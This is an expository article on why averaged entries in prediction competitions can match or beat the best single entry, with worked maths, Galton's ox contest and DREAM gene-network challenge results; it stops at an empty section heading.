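# The wisdom of crowds in competitions: why combined entries can beat the best single entry

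## What it means for a combined entry to beat the best one

In a prediction competition, separate teams answer the same questions, and an organiser who holds the true answers scores them. The questions may concern how a group of patients will respond to treatment, the shape of a protein, or next quarter's sales. Each team submits an entry, which contains its answers to all the questions. Afterwards, the organiser can compute a combined entry from several teams' entries by a fixed rule, such as averaging their answers to each question. In many contests the combined entry has scored about as well as the winner, and in some it has scored better. Researchers usually discuss this as the "wisdom of crowds", after the title of James Surowiecki's popular 2004 book.

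A combined entry that beats the winning team is much more impressive than one that beats only the typical team, but researchers use the same phrase for both results.

### How a competition works

Machine-learning researchers call the standard design the common task framework. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, credit the term to the linguist Mark Liberman and take their list of its parts from the statistician David Donoho. The parts are a public set of training data, in which every case comes with its answer; enrolled competitors, who all try to infer a prediction rule from those data; and a referee, who applies each rule to a test set, whose answers the competitors cannot see, and reports the score.

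The hidden answers matter because people who mark their own work can choose which results to report. Kutz and colleagues trained one small neural network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve, changing only the random starting point. All the runs fitted the training data about equally well. On a wider range, where the network had to extrapolate, the typical error was about 29 in the best run and 185 in the worst, with an average near 67. A team testing itself could retrain until it got an error near 29 and report only that run.

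Most contests also show a leaderboard, a public ranking of entries, while they run. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the organiser scores the live leaderboard on one part of the test set and keeps the rest private for the final ranking. Organisers split the test set because every reported score reveals a little about the answers. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in reasoning puzzles, had by 2024 reported some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk that entrants had begun to fit those particular tasks. Organisers therefore often limit submissions. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge*, a report from the DREAM series of biomedical contests, gives a maximum of five per team. Other long-running series,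 such as the M competitions in forecasting, differ in detail but also compare separate entrants on answers the entrants did not have.

A combined entry can be easy to build. In another DREAM contest, teams predicted how the concentrations of several proteins would change over time. *Network topology and parameter estimation* describes how the organisers averaged the teams' predictions for each protein at each time point, first across the two best teams, then the three best, and so on up to all twelve. An average that weights every entry equally is a simple average, and a simple average of the k highest-ranked entries is a top-k average.

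### Galton's ox

The standard example is much older than these contests. At the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it what they thought a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, which left 787, as he reported in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907). The contest had no leaderboard, but it had the other essentials of a modern one, including an answer that nobody could look up beforehand.

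Galton gave the median guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198, but both figures are wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) reports finding the organiser's letter among Galton's working papers in London. It put the dressed weight at 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 pounds. The median, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses, was 1,208 pounds. In a draft, Galton had correctly stated the median's error as 11 pounds but miscopied the weight as 1,198, so the subtraction no longer worked. Somebody, presumably Galton, then fixed it by changing the last digit of the median instead of the weight. The article didn't include the mean. Galton supplied it a few weeks later, after a reader had tried to estimate it from the published table, and it was 1,197 pounds, equal to the true weight to the nearest pound.

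One competitor also guessed the weight exactly. Galton's worksheets show a single card, the 353rd in the ranking, with the figure 1,197 on it, so the mean tied with the best entry. Popular retellings tend to omit this card. The worksheets contradict both Vice, which told its readers that no one guessed the weight correctly, and the podcast Skeptoid, which called the crowd "smarter than even the very best expert guess".

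The tie also depended on using the mean. The median of the same 787 cards missed by 11 pounds, and Galton's published table implies that roughly one competitor in ten came closer than that. Both the mean and the median did much better than the ordinary competitor, since half the cards were off by 35 pounds or more. The crowd was also knowledgeable. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority of entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. The competition also involved only one ox, so the exact hit is little evidence of how the mean would have done on the next.

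### Four yardsticks

When a contest has only one question, the best entry on that question is also the best entry overall. With several questions, the best entry on a given question may not be the best overall, so "the combination won" can mean at least four different things.

The easiest test for a combined entry is whether its error is smaller than the mean of its members' errors. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some researchers take this to be what the wisdom of crowds means. But when the entries are simply averaged and scored by squared error, the combination can never do worse than that mean, so passing the test is not a discovery. A combination can pass even when most of its members were more accurate. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) examined forecasts from a survey of professional economists run by the Federal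 Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found one case in which about 85% of the 39 forecasters were closer to the truth than their average was. Four of the 39 were so far off that they raised the mean individual error above the error of the average.

At the other extreme, one can compare the combination on each question with whichever member came closest on that question. Reia and Fontanari did this for 8,650 forecasts. The average beat every economist in 1.7% of them, and beat most of the economists in 66.8%. They conclude that the reputation of crowds rests largely on selective attention to the successes. That seems fair for stories about single questions, including Galton's ox, but it applies much less to competitions, because the closest forecaster often changes from one question to the next and no single entrant could have come first on all of them. The standard is also hard to meet even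 without bias. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread and no bias, the average still beat everyone in only 16.3% of cases.

Competitions rank entries by their total score over all questions, so a combined entry has to beat the single entry with the best overall score once the results are in. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) shows how much ranking by total score can differ from ranking question by question. The researchers put 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 topics, to about 1,700 people online. They used the median as the combined answer for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. Ranked against individuals one question at a time, the combined answer was on average at the 66th percentile for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice. Ranked over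 whole topics, it was at the 86th and 87th, respectively.

The answers were the same in both rankings, but the combined answer ranked higher when scores were added up across questions because it was steadier than individuals, who often did well on one question and badly on another. The gain varied with the topic. It was 32 percentage points for retail prices, where hardly anyone was consistently good, and 13 for the populations of countries, where some respondents plainly knew the subject. Even at the 86th percentile, the combined answer was behind about one respondent in seven. *Crowd IQ* (2024) found a similar pattern in pooled answers to an intelligence test. The pooled score was always far above the average member's. It beat the smartest member's score when the group came from a narrow band of ability, such as IQs between 95 and 105, but not in large groups of very mixed ability.

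The remaining comparison is with an entry chosen before the answers are known, when one can pick only an entry that looks promising. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) build their definition on this case in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, calling a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member drawn with probabilities fixed in advance. Equal probabilities mean picking a member at random, which gives the comparison with the average member again. Unequal probabilities can represent a choice based on past performance, for which the leaderboard would be the obvious guide in a competition. They conclude that a weighted combination is almost always preferable to picking one member, unless one can identify the best member with certainty.

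In challenge reports, "best" normally means the single entry that the organisers find to be best after scoring. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, on the third round of DREAM, identifies "best-performers" by how improbable their scores would be under a null model and by a clear gap to the other teams, and sometimes names several for one challenge. The report on a later DREAM contest about leukaemia, *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, likewise compares its averages with the "top performing model". But its reason for recommending combination is that in real situations nobody has the answers, so nobody can be certain which model is best. This argument concerns an entry chosen before the answers are known, so it can be sound even in a contest where the winner beat the average.

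The combination can also depend on hindsight. A top-k average requires ranking the entries, and if the ranking comes from the final scores, as in the protein example above, nobody could have computed that average while the answers were still secret. The simple average of all entries does not have this problem.

### Two questions, two entries

A small example shows that the yardsticks can give different results. Suppose there are two questions, the true value for each is 0, and the score is the total squared error, so lower is better.

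| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0 | |
| Entry A | 0 | 4 | 0 + 16 = 16 |
| Entry B | 4 | 0 | 16 + 0 = 16 |
| Simple average | 2 | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Entry A is perfect on the first question and entry B on the second, so the average is not the best answer to either. Over both questions, though, the average has half the error of either entry, so it wins the contest without coming first on any question. Because it beats the best single entry, it also beats the average member and any entry one might have picked beforehand.

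The average's win depends on how the contest is scored. Squaring makes one miss of 4 count as much as four misses of 2. A, B and the average would have tied at 4 each if the organiser had added up the distances from the truth without squaring them.

Suppose instead that A is the stronger entry, with answers 0 and 1, and B is unchanged. The averaged answers are then 2 and 0.5, and their total squared error is 4.25, compared with 1 for A and 16 for B. The average still does better than the mean of the two totals, which is 8.5, but much worse than A. Someone with good grounds for trusting A should have used A alone. Someone who could only have chosen between A and B by tossing a coin would have had an expected error of 8.5, so the average was the better choice.

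### The conditions usually named

The success of combined entries is usually attributed to three properties of the individual entries. Accuracy means that each entry carries some real information about the true values. Diversity means that the entries' answers spread out around their average. Independence means that the teams did not copy one another or rely on the same flawed source. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* that an aggregate of teams' solutions is often more accurate than any one of them, provided the teams worked independently.

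## Why an average can have a smaller error than every entry in it

When a combined entry is a simple average scored by squared error, an exact formula relates its score to the accuracy and diversity of its members. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the formula for groups of neural networks in the mid-1990s, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and the social scientist Scott Page later popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem. The formula has no term for independence, which matters only for how errors behave over many questions.

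### The identity

Suppose that the true value is 10 and that three teams answer 8, 12 and 13. Their average is 11.

| | Answer | Error | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 8 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
| Entry B | 12 | +2 | 4 | 1 |
| Entry C | 13 | +3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean of the column | 11 | +1 | 5.67 | 4.67 |

The average has a squared error of 5.67 minus 4.67, or 1. The closest entries, A and B, each have a squared error of 4, so the average beats all three entries.

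The same subtraction works for any set of numbers. An entry's error is the average's error plus the entry's own distance from the average. For entry A, −2 = 1 + (−3). With aᵢ for the answers, ā for their average and t for the truth, this becomes

aᵢ − t = (ā − t) + (aᵢ − ā)

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term, 2(ā − t)(aᵢ − ā). Distances from an average always sum to zero (here −3 + 1 + 2), so the cross term vanishes when one takes the mean over all entries. After rearranging, what remains is

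(ā − t)² = mean of (aᵢ − t)² − mean of (aᵢ − ā)²

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the entries minus their diversity. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is a version of Pythagoras' theorem in a space with one axis per entry.

The identity holds for any entries, even if they are biased or copied from one another. It holds for a whole test set too, because one can add it up question by question. Krogh and Vedelsby also gave a weighted form, for positive weights that sum to one.

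The diversity term does not contain the true answer, t, so an organiser can compute it before anyone knows the answers. Because the average's squared error cannot be negative, the diversity is a lower limit on the entries' mean squared error. Wide disagreement therefore means that the entries have a large mean squared error, but close agreement does not mean that they have a small one, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

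Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite the identity to explain why all combinations of models work, although it covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean. If the organiser adds up plain distances from the truth, the average's error still never exceeds the mean error of its members, but it is smaller only on questions where the entries err on both sides of the truth. That is why the average in the earlier two-question example only tied with its members once the errors were no longer squared. Wood and colleagues derive matching formulas for some other scores, each with its own way of combining entries. The formula for the logarithmic score, which rates probabilities, uses a rescaled geometric mean. For majority votes, they prove that no measure of disagreement alone can determine how much combining helps, because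 the effect of disagreement depends on the right answer.

### What the identity guarantees

Diversity is a mean of squares, so it cannot be negative. The average's squared error therefore never exceeds the mean squared error of the entries, and the two are equal only when all the entries are identical.

For the average to beat the best entry, the diversity has to be larger than the gap between the entries' mean squared error and the best entry's squared error. With answers of 8, 12 and 13, the gap is 5.67 − 4 = 1.67, and the diversity is 4.67, so the average beats the best entry. In the earlier example of a strong entry and a weak one, the two totals were 1 and 16, so the mean was 8.5 and the gap was 7.5. The diversity was only 4.25, so the average had a larger error than the strong entry.

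On a single question, the average can beat every entry only if some answers are too high and others too low. If all of them are too high, the lowest is closer to the truth than the average. Over many questions, the average can beat every entry even if no single question has errors in both directions. In the first two-question example, no answer was too low, but the average still had a smaller total squared error than either entry because the two entries missed on different questions.

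### Why more diversity is not a recipe

An organiser who makes the entries more diverse will not necessarily reduce the error of their average, even though diversity has a minus sign in the identity. Reia and Fontanari argue that diversity and individual error cannot vary independently, since both depend on the same answers. Changing an answer to increase diversity will usually change individual error as well, and the identity alone does not show which change will be larger.

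The three answers from before show how this can go either way. The truth is still 10.

| Answers | Average | Squared error of the average | Mean squared error of the entries | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 13 | 11 | 1 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 12 | 4 | 14.67 | 10.67 |
| 5, 12, 13 | 10 | 0 | 12.67 | 12.67 |

Changing 13 to 16 or changing 8 to 5 makes one entry worse by three units and more than doubles the diversity. But the original average was slightly too high, so the change to 16 quadruples its squared error, while the change to 5 reduces that error to zero.

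Romaniega gives a similar case with two answers and a true value of 0.5, in which diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold, from about 0.0025 to 0.1056. He also notes that making the entries accurate enough guarantees an accurate average, because the squared error of the average can't exceed the mean squared error of the entries. Increasing diversity doesn't guarantee this. Diversity can't exceed the mean squared error either, so a large enough increase in diversity raises the mean squared error, and with it the upper limit on the squared error of the average. Romaniega criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small error.

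Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree, but only if this did not increase the individual errors. To try to produce such disagreement, they trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple wave-shaped function, leaving out a different portion of the examples for each network. This made the networks less alike but also gave each of them less to learn from. When they left out 40 examples per network, the combined error was about the same as when they left out none. In other versions of the experiment, leaving examples out sometimes reduced the combined error and sometimes increased it.

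Reia and Fontanari also found that the average of the professional economists' forecasts tended to be further off when the forecasters disagreed more. This does not contradict the identity, because hard questions increase both disagreement and individual error. Their simulated forecasters, who had no bias and worked independently, showed the same pattern more strongly. The correlation does undermine any claim that wide disagreement on a question is a sign of an accurate average.

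The theorem has at least two uses in competitions, so the conclusion that it is largely irrelevant to the practical decision of whether to trust a crowd goes too far there. If two groups of entries have the same mean squared error, the average of the more diverse group must have the smaller error. And once the organiser has scored the entries, they can use the theorem to calculate exactly how much of the combined entry's result came from its members' accuracy and how much from their differences.

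*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the equation to changes between people's initial and final opinions. The change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Suppose the teams that answered 8, 12 and 13 talk to each other and all settle on 11. Their mean squared error falls from 5.67 to 1 and each team has improved, but the average is still 11, so its error hasn't changed.

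### Bias and variance

The identity describes answers that already exist. Predicting whether an average will do well requires some assumption about how each entry's errors are distributed across questions, which statisticians usually describe by their bias and variance. An entry's bias is its average error, so an entry that overestimates by 3 units on average has a bias of 3. Its variance measures how widely its errors scatter around that average. Expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, so an entry with no bias can still be poor if it misses widely in both directions.

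In machine learning, scatter usually means how much a model's predictions would vary if someone retrained it on fresh data. Wood and colleagues use that definition to extend the identity. Apart from noise that no model could predict, the expected error of a combination equals its members' average bias (squared bias, for squared error) plus their average variance, minus their expected diversity. More diversity reduces the expected error only if bias and variance stay the same.

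They show this with bagging, which trains each member on a different random resample of the data. When they combined more decision trees of a fixed depth to predict house prices, the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant and the diversity grew, so the whole improvement came from diversity. In another test, on recognising handwritten digits, they compared a group of small neural networks with a group of larger ones. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones did better as a group because their individual bias and variance were much lower.

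### When the average of two entries beats the better one

Take two unbiased entries. The better one has errors of typical size σ (their standard deviation), and the worse one has errors r times as large. Their error correlation ρ is 1 if they always miss in the same direction and in proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between their misses, and −1 if their misses are always opposite and in proportion. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

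(σ² + r²σ² + 2ρrσ²) / 4

The average beats the better entry if this is smaller than σ². Multiplying by 4, dividing by σ² and subtracting 1 gives the condition

r² + 2ρr < 3

| Error correlation ρ | Limit on r | Same limit as a ratio of mean squared errors | Mean squared error of the average if both entries have 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
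| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.95 |

If two entries' errors are uncorrelated, their average beats the better entry as long as the worse one has less than three times its mean squared error. *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021) uses this as a rule of thumb for whether to average a new forecast of electricity demand with the grid operator's own. The limit falls quickly as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the worse entry's errors can be only 5% larger, and averaging two equally good entries reduces the mean squared error by only 5%. An entry with errors twice as large as the better one's helps only if the correlation is below −0.25.

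The failures in this table come from using equal weights. In an appendix on averaging two uncertain quantities, the nuclear-physics paper *Study of the Log-third-difference method for the computation of even-odd staggering* (2024) maps the same region where the simple average is worse than the better value alone. It adds that an average whose weights account for the error sizes and the correlation always improves on the better value. The one exception is when ρ equals 1/r, where the best weight for the worse entry is zero. If ρ is higher, that weight is negative. But setting these weights requires knowing r and ρ, and in a competition both have to be estimated from limited data.

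The condition also works for biased entries on an actual test set if the definitions change slightly. Let r be the ratio of the two root mean squared errors, and let ρ be the mean product of the two errors divided by the product of their root mean squared errors. The inequality is then exact, with no assumption about how the errors arose. In the earlier example, the strong entry missed by 0 and 1 and the weak one by 4 and 0. The products of their errors are all zero, so ρ = 0, but r = 4, so the condition fails because r² = 16 is far above 3.

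### More entries, and a floor

Now suppose that there are N unbiased entries, all with error variance σ² and with the same correlation ρ between every pair. To get the variance of their average, one adds up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divides by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Only the second part, (1 − ρ)/N, shrinks as the number of entries grows. The first part stays the same, so adding entries of the same kind cannot bring the mean squared error of the average below ρσ². The table gives this error as a fraction of a single entry's.

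| Number of entries | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred entries reduces the error slightly less than averaging two uncorrelated ones. Whatever the correlation, five entries give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%. As long as the correlation is below 1, the average of equally accurate entries has a smaller expected error than any one of them. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that no other weights would do better than equal ones in this symmetrical case.

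Real entries differ in accuracy. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, writes the variance of the average for unbiased entries in general as

(1/N) × average variance + ((N − 1)/N) × average covariance

With ten entries, the covariances already have 90% of the weight. The average beats the best entry whenever this sum is smaller than the best entry's variance. Käso also derives a simpler test that needs only the average correlation and the variances of the best and worst entries. The average is sure to win if the average correlation is no higher than

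(N × best variance / worst variance − 1) / (N − 1)

This limit is 0.44 for ten entries whose best has half the error variance of the worst. The test is reliable as long as no two entries have negatively correlated errors, but it is stricter than necessary because it assumes every entry is as bad as the worst. For two entries with r = 1.2, the test requires a correlation of at most 0.39, while the exact condition only requires one below 0.65.

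Käso checked it on the M4 competition, a forecasting contest with 100,000 time series, by averaging the 5, 10 or 15 best forecasts for each series. Where the correlation was below the limit, the average beat the best forecast in at least 97% of cases for every type of series. He also tried a looser limit, which replaces the worst variance with the midpoint between the best and worst variances. The average won in about 72% of cases between the two limits, and in at most 12% above the looser one. Käso computed the correlations from the same errors that decided the comparison, so the results check the arithmetic and how strict the limits are, but don't show that anyone could have predicted the winner beforehand.

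### Shared error

The floor is easier to understand if we split each entry's error into two parts. One part, s, is shared by all entries on a given question, perhaps because every team relied on the same faulty measurement. The other part, uᵢ, is specific to entry i. If s has variance ρσ² and the individual parts are uncorrelated with it and with each other, the correlation between any two entries' errors is ρ. Averaging reduces the individual parts but leaves s unchanged.

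A bias that all entries have in common behaves in the same way. If every entry is off by b on average, the mean squared error of the average becomes

b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The constant bias b and the changing part s are both shared error, so neither affects diversity. If all three teams in the first example had answered 5 units higher, with 13, 17 and 18, the diversity would still be 4.67, but the squared error of the average would rise from 1 to 36. An organiser who looks only at how much the entries disagree cannot detect shared error.

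*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* reports estimates made by students at the University of São Paulo. When 105 of them guessed how many sweets were in a jar, the mean guess was 531, which is 16.5% below the true count of 636. Another 139 students estimated the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Their mean estimate was 1.8% too low for the strip but 28.4% too low for the book.

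The researchers drew random groups from the same guesses and counted how often a group's mean came within 5% of the truth. For the paper strip, larger groups did so more often. For the sweets, groups of five did best, with a 14% chance, and a single random guess was more likely to come that close than the mean of twenty or more. As a group grew, its mean settled near 531, outside the 5% range, whereas the mean of a small group could land near 636 by luck.

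Shared error raises the mean squared error of both the best entry and the average, so it does not by itself help the best entry against the average. The mean guess for the sweets was still better than 70% of the individual guesses. A shared bias does make the gain from averaging proportionally smaller. If the bias is twice as large as σ and the errors are otherwise uncorrelated, one entry has a mean squared error of 5σ², and averaging any number of entries cannot reduce it below 4σ². Without the bias, averaging enough entries could bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

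The average can do worse than the best entry when one team knows something that lets it avoid an error the others share. Suppose nine of ten entries have this same bias of 2σ and the tenth has none. The average keeps nine tenths of the bias, so its mean squared error is about 3.3σ², compared with σ² for the tenth entry.

### A general inequality

The conditions so far are all special cases of the definition of a wise crowd by Davis-Stober and colleagues, which compares a weighted average with one member drawn by chance. Let wᵢ be the weight of entry i in the combination and pᵢ the probability of choosing that entry instead. Let bᵢ be its bias, cᵢᵢ its error variance and cᵢⱼ the covariance between its errors and those of entry j. In terms of errors, the crowd is wise if

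(Σ wᵢbᵢ)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ < Σ pᵢ(bᵢ² + cᵢᵢ)

The left-hand side is the expected squared error of the combination. Biases in opposite directions can cancel there because they are weighted and summed before squaring. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of the chosen entry, which has no covariance terms because it involves only one entry.

If all weights and probabilities are 1/N, the difference between the two sides is the expected diversity. If the best entry is chosen with probability 1, the inequality becomes the condition for the combination to beat the best entry. For two unbiased entries with equal weights, that condition is r² + 2ρr < 3.

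A simple average can fail this test when someone is good at picking the better entries. But Davis-Stober and colleagues show that some set of weights, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd wise. By the weighted identity, one way to find such weights is to weight each entry by its probability of being chosen. The combination then beats the chosen entry on average by the expected weighted diversity, however good the selection is, unless all the entries with nonzero weight agree.

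Picking a single entry beats averaging only if the picker is very reliable. Suppose two entries are unbiased and uncorrelated, and one has errors twice as large as the other, so their mean squared errors are σ² and 4σ². Their simple average has a mean squared error of 1.25σ², slightly worse than the better entry. Someone who picks the better entry with probability p has an expected squared error of (4 − 3p)σ², which is below 1.25σ² only if p is above about 92%. If the correlation is 0.5 instead, the average has a mean squared error of 1.75σ², and picking does better when p is above 75%.

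### Why independence is not the goal

In the inequality, every covariance between two positively weighted entries adds to the error of the combination if it is positive and subtracts from it if it is negative. Negative correlation can therefore reduce the error more than independence, which popular accounts of crowd wisdom usually recommend so that errors cancel out. For two equally accurate unbiased entries, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0 reduces the mean squared error of the average from 0.75σ² to 0.5σ², and lowering it to −0.5 reduces the error to 0.25σ². Davis-Stober and colleagues accordingly find that crowds are wisest when their members' judgments systematically differ as much as possible, and they report that data from two earlier studies confirm this.

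Suppose one team's model always overreacts to change and another's underreacts. When sales rise by 10, they predict rises of 14 and 6, and when sales fall by 10, they predict falls of 14 and 6. Their errors are completely dependent, since anyone who knows one can work out the other, but the average of their predictions is right every time.

Some machine-learning methods deliberately make their models depend on one another. Wood and colleagues contrast bagging, which trains its models separately, with boosting, which builds them one after another and directs each new model at the errors of the earlier ones. The later models are useful because of this dependence.

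Teams in a competition do not normally coordinate in this way. Working separately helps keep the correlation between their errors low, because one team's mistake cannot spread to the others, but it does not guarantee uncorrelated errors. Käso observes that forecast errors are mostly positively correlated because forecasters often use similar models and data. Forecasters can do so even if they never speak to each other.

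The more entries there are, the less their errors can oppose each other on average. Because the variance of an average cannot be negative, the average correlation among the errors of N equally accurate entries cannot be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two entries, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. In a large contest, the average correlation therefore cannot be much below zero, and the realistic aim is to bring a positive correlation closer to zero.

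Adding a less accurate entry improves the average only if it adds enough diversity to outweigh the added error. A 2015 follow-up, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, finds that in large groups the best composition trades diversity against accuracy at a constant rate. Under the identity, that rate is one for one, so an extra entry that raises the group's mean squared error by 2 units must raise the group's diversity by more than 2 for the average to improve.

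## Results from biological and medical challenges

Most of the evidence about combined entries in biology comes from the DREAM contests, and the most thorough study covers the fifth round, in which teams reconstructed gene networks. Later contests on tumour mutations, cancer drugs and medical images gave more mixed results. In several of them, the organisers chose which entries to combine after seeing the scores.

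### Gene networks in DREAM5

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. A gene regulatory network is a map of which factor controls which gene. Researchers try to infer these maps from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once under many conditions. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) describes a contest in which teams did this for the bacteria *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, for baker's yeast and for a simulated network. The *E. coli* data came from 805 microarrays and covered 4,297 genes and 296 possible regulators, giving about 1.3 million possible links. The organisers concealed the names of the genes and organisms so that nobody could look up known links. For each network, teams submitted a list of links ordered from most to least likely,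 and the organisers accepted the first 100,000.

The organisers scored three of the four networks and left out *S. aureus* because too few of its links were known. They knew every link in the simulated network. For *E. coli* they used 2,066 links with strong experimental evidence, and for yeast they used links supported by both binding experiments and DNA patterns conserved in evolution. A list scored higher the closer the true links were to the top. The organisers calculated how probable each result would be for a random list, took logarithms and averaged them over the three networks. A difference of one point in the overall score therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in the typical probability.

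Twenty-nine teams entered, and the organisers ran six widely used tools themselves, for a total of 35 methods. To combine the teams' lists, the organisers sorted the links by their average rank across the lists. They included every team, so the selection did not depend on the scores.

| Network | Place of the combined entry against the 35 methods | Best individual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1st | Two regression methods |
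| *E. coli* | 3rd | One based on random forests, one on analysis of variance |
| Yeast | 6th | Two that each combined several techniques |
| Overall score | 1st | The same two as for *E. coli* |

The combined entry had by far the best overall score, although two methods beat it on *E. coli* and five on yeast. As in the earlier example with two questions, it won on the total because the leaders on one network fell behind on another. The scoring may also have helped, because logarithms of small probabilities have no upper limit, so a very large margin on one network can make up for a modest result elsewhere. But the combined entry never ranked below sixth out of 35, and no single method was as consistent. A biologist with a newly studied organism can't tell beforehand which method will suit it, so this consistency matters more to them than the win.

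### What the follow-up tests showed

Marbach and colleagues then combined random sets of methods, of different sizes, and compared each combination with its own members. Combinations of only five methods did better on average than individual methods, and larger combinations did better still. With 20 methods, the combination ranked first or second when compared with its members in 98% of cases.

The earlier formula for equally accurate entries predicts this kind of curve, with most of the gain coming from the first few entries. The formula applies to squared error, though, and DREAM5 scored ranked lists, so it can explain the direction of these results but not their size.

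The organisers next tested whether it helped to combine dissimilar methods. They compared the submitted lists with one another, without using the true links, and found four clusters that largely matched the type of method. They then combined randomly chosen sets of three methods, and sets from different clusters scored higher than sets from the same cluster. For example, if errors correlated at 0.8 within a cluster and 0.4 between clusters, the average of three equally accurate entries would have 87% of a single entry's mean squared error if they came from the same cluster and 60% if they came from different ones.

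The organisers also showed where the methods' errors differed. In a feed-forward loop, gene A controls gene B, and both control gene C. Regression and Bayesian methods look for regulators that act independently, so they often missed links in these loops. Methods based on correlation or mutual information, a more general measure of dependence, found the loops more reliably. But they also tended to report a false direct link from A to C in simple cascades, where A controls C only through B. Averaging lists from both types of method can lower the rank of a false link that only one type ranks highly.

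Some of the 35 methods were combinations of several techniques by one team. They performed more consistently across the networks than other types of method, but not as well as the combination of all the teams' methods. Marbach and colleagues suggest that the techniques they combined were not diverse enough.

In the last test, the organisers started with a combination that left out the five lowest-scoring methods, and adding those five one by one hardly changed the score. When they instead started without the five highest-scoring methods, adding those raised the score substantially.

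A rough calculation shows why five bad lists did so little harm. Suppose each of 24 lists is the sum of a signal, which is the same in all of them, and noise. The signal and the noise each have a variance of 1 unit, and the noise in any two lists has a correlation of 0.5. Adding up the ranks gives a noise variance of 24 + (24 × 23 × 0.5) = 300 units. A purely random list has the same spread of ranks as the others but no signal, so all 2 units of its variance are noise. Five independent random lists therefore add 10 units of noise variance, or about 3%. They don't change the signal, and the final ranking depends only on the order of the sums.

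The harm would be greater if the bad lists agreed with one another. Five copies of one random list would add 50 units instead of 10. Marbach and colleagues estimated that the combined list stays robust until about 20% of the methods are poor.

In the same calculation, five more ordinary lists would barely improve the signal-to-noise ratio, because their noise mostly repeats the noise already present. The gain from the five best methods therefore suggests that they were more accurate than the rest, made different errors, or both.

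### Errors that the gene-network methods shared

The combined entry could not correct mistakes that most methods shared. The methods generally rely on the assumption that when the activity of a transcription factor rises or falls, the activity of its target genes changes with it. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true in the *E. coli* data but not in the yeast data, probably because much more regulation in yeast happens after a gene has been read. On average, the methods recovered links less reliably for yeast than for the other two scored networks, and combining their lists could not supply the missing information. The set of known yeast links was also less complete, which may explain some of the low scores.

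The organisers also tested 53 previously unobserved links in the combined *E. coli* network. They compared normal bacteria with bacteria that lacked the relevant transcription factor, and the results supported 23 of the links, or 43%. The success rate varied greatly between factors. The experiments supported 10 of 12 links for a factor that regulates the production of purines, which are building blocks of DNA, but none for a factor that controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose. The microarray data included no experiment with rhamnose, so all 29 teams lacked the same evidence. This does not fully explain the failure, because the data included no experiment with copper either, yet the tests supported four of seven new links for a copper-sensing factor.

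### Earlier signs in DREAM2 and DREAM3

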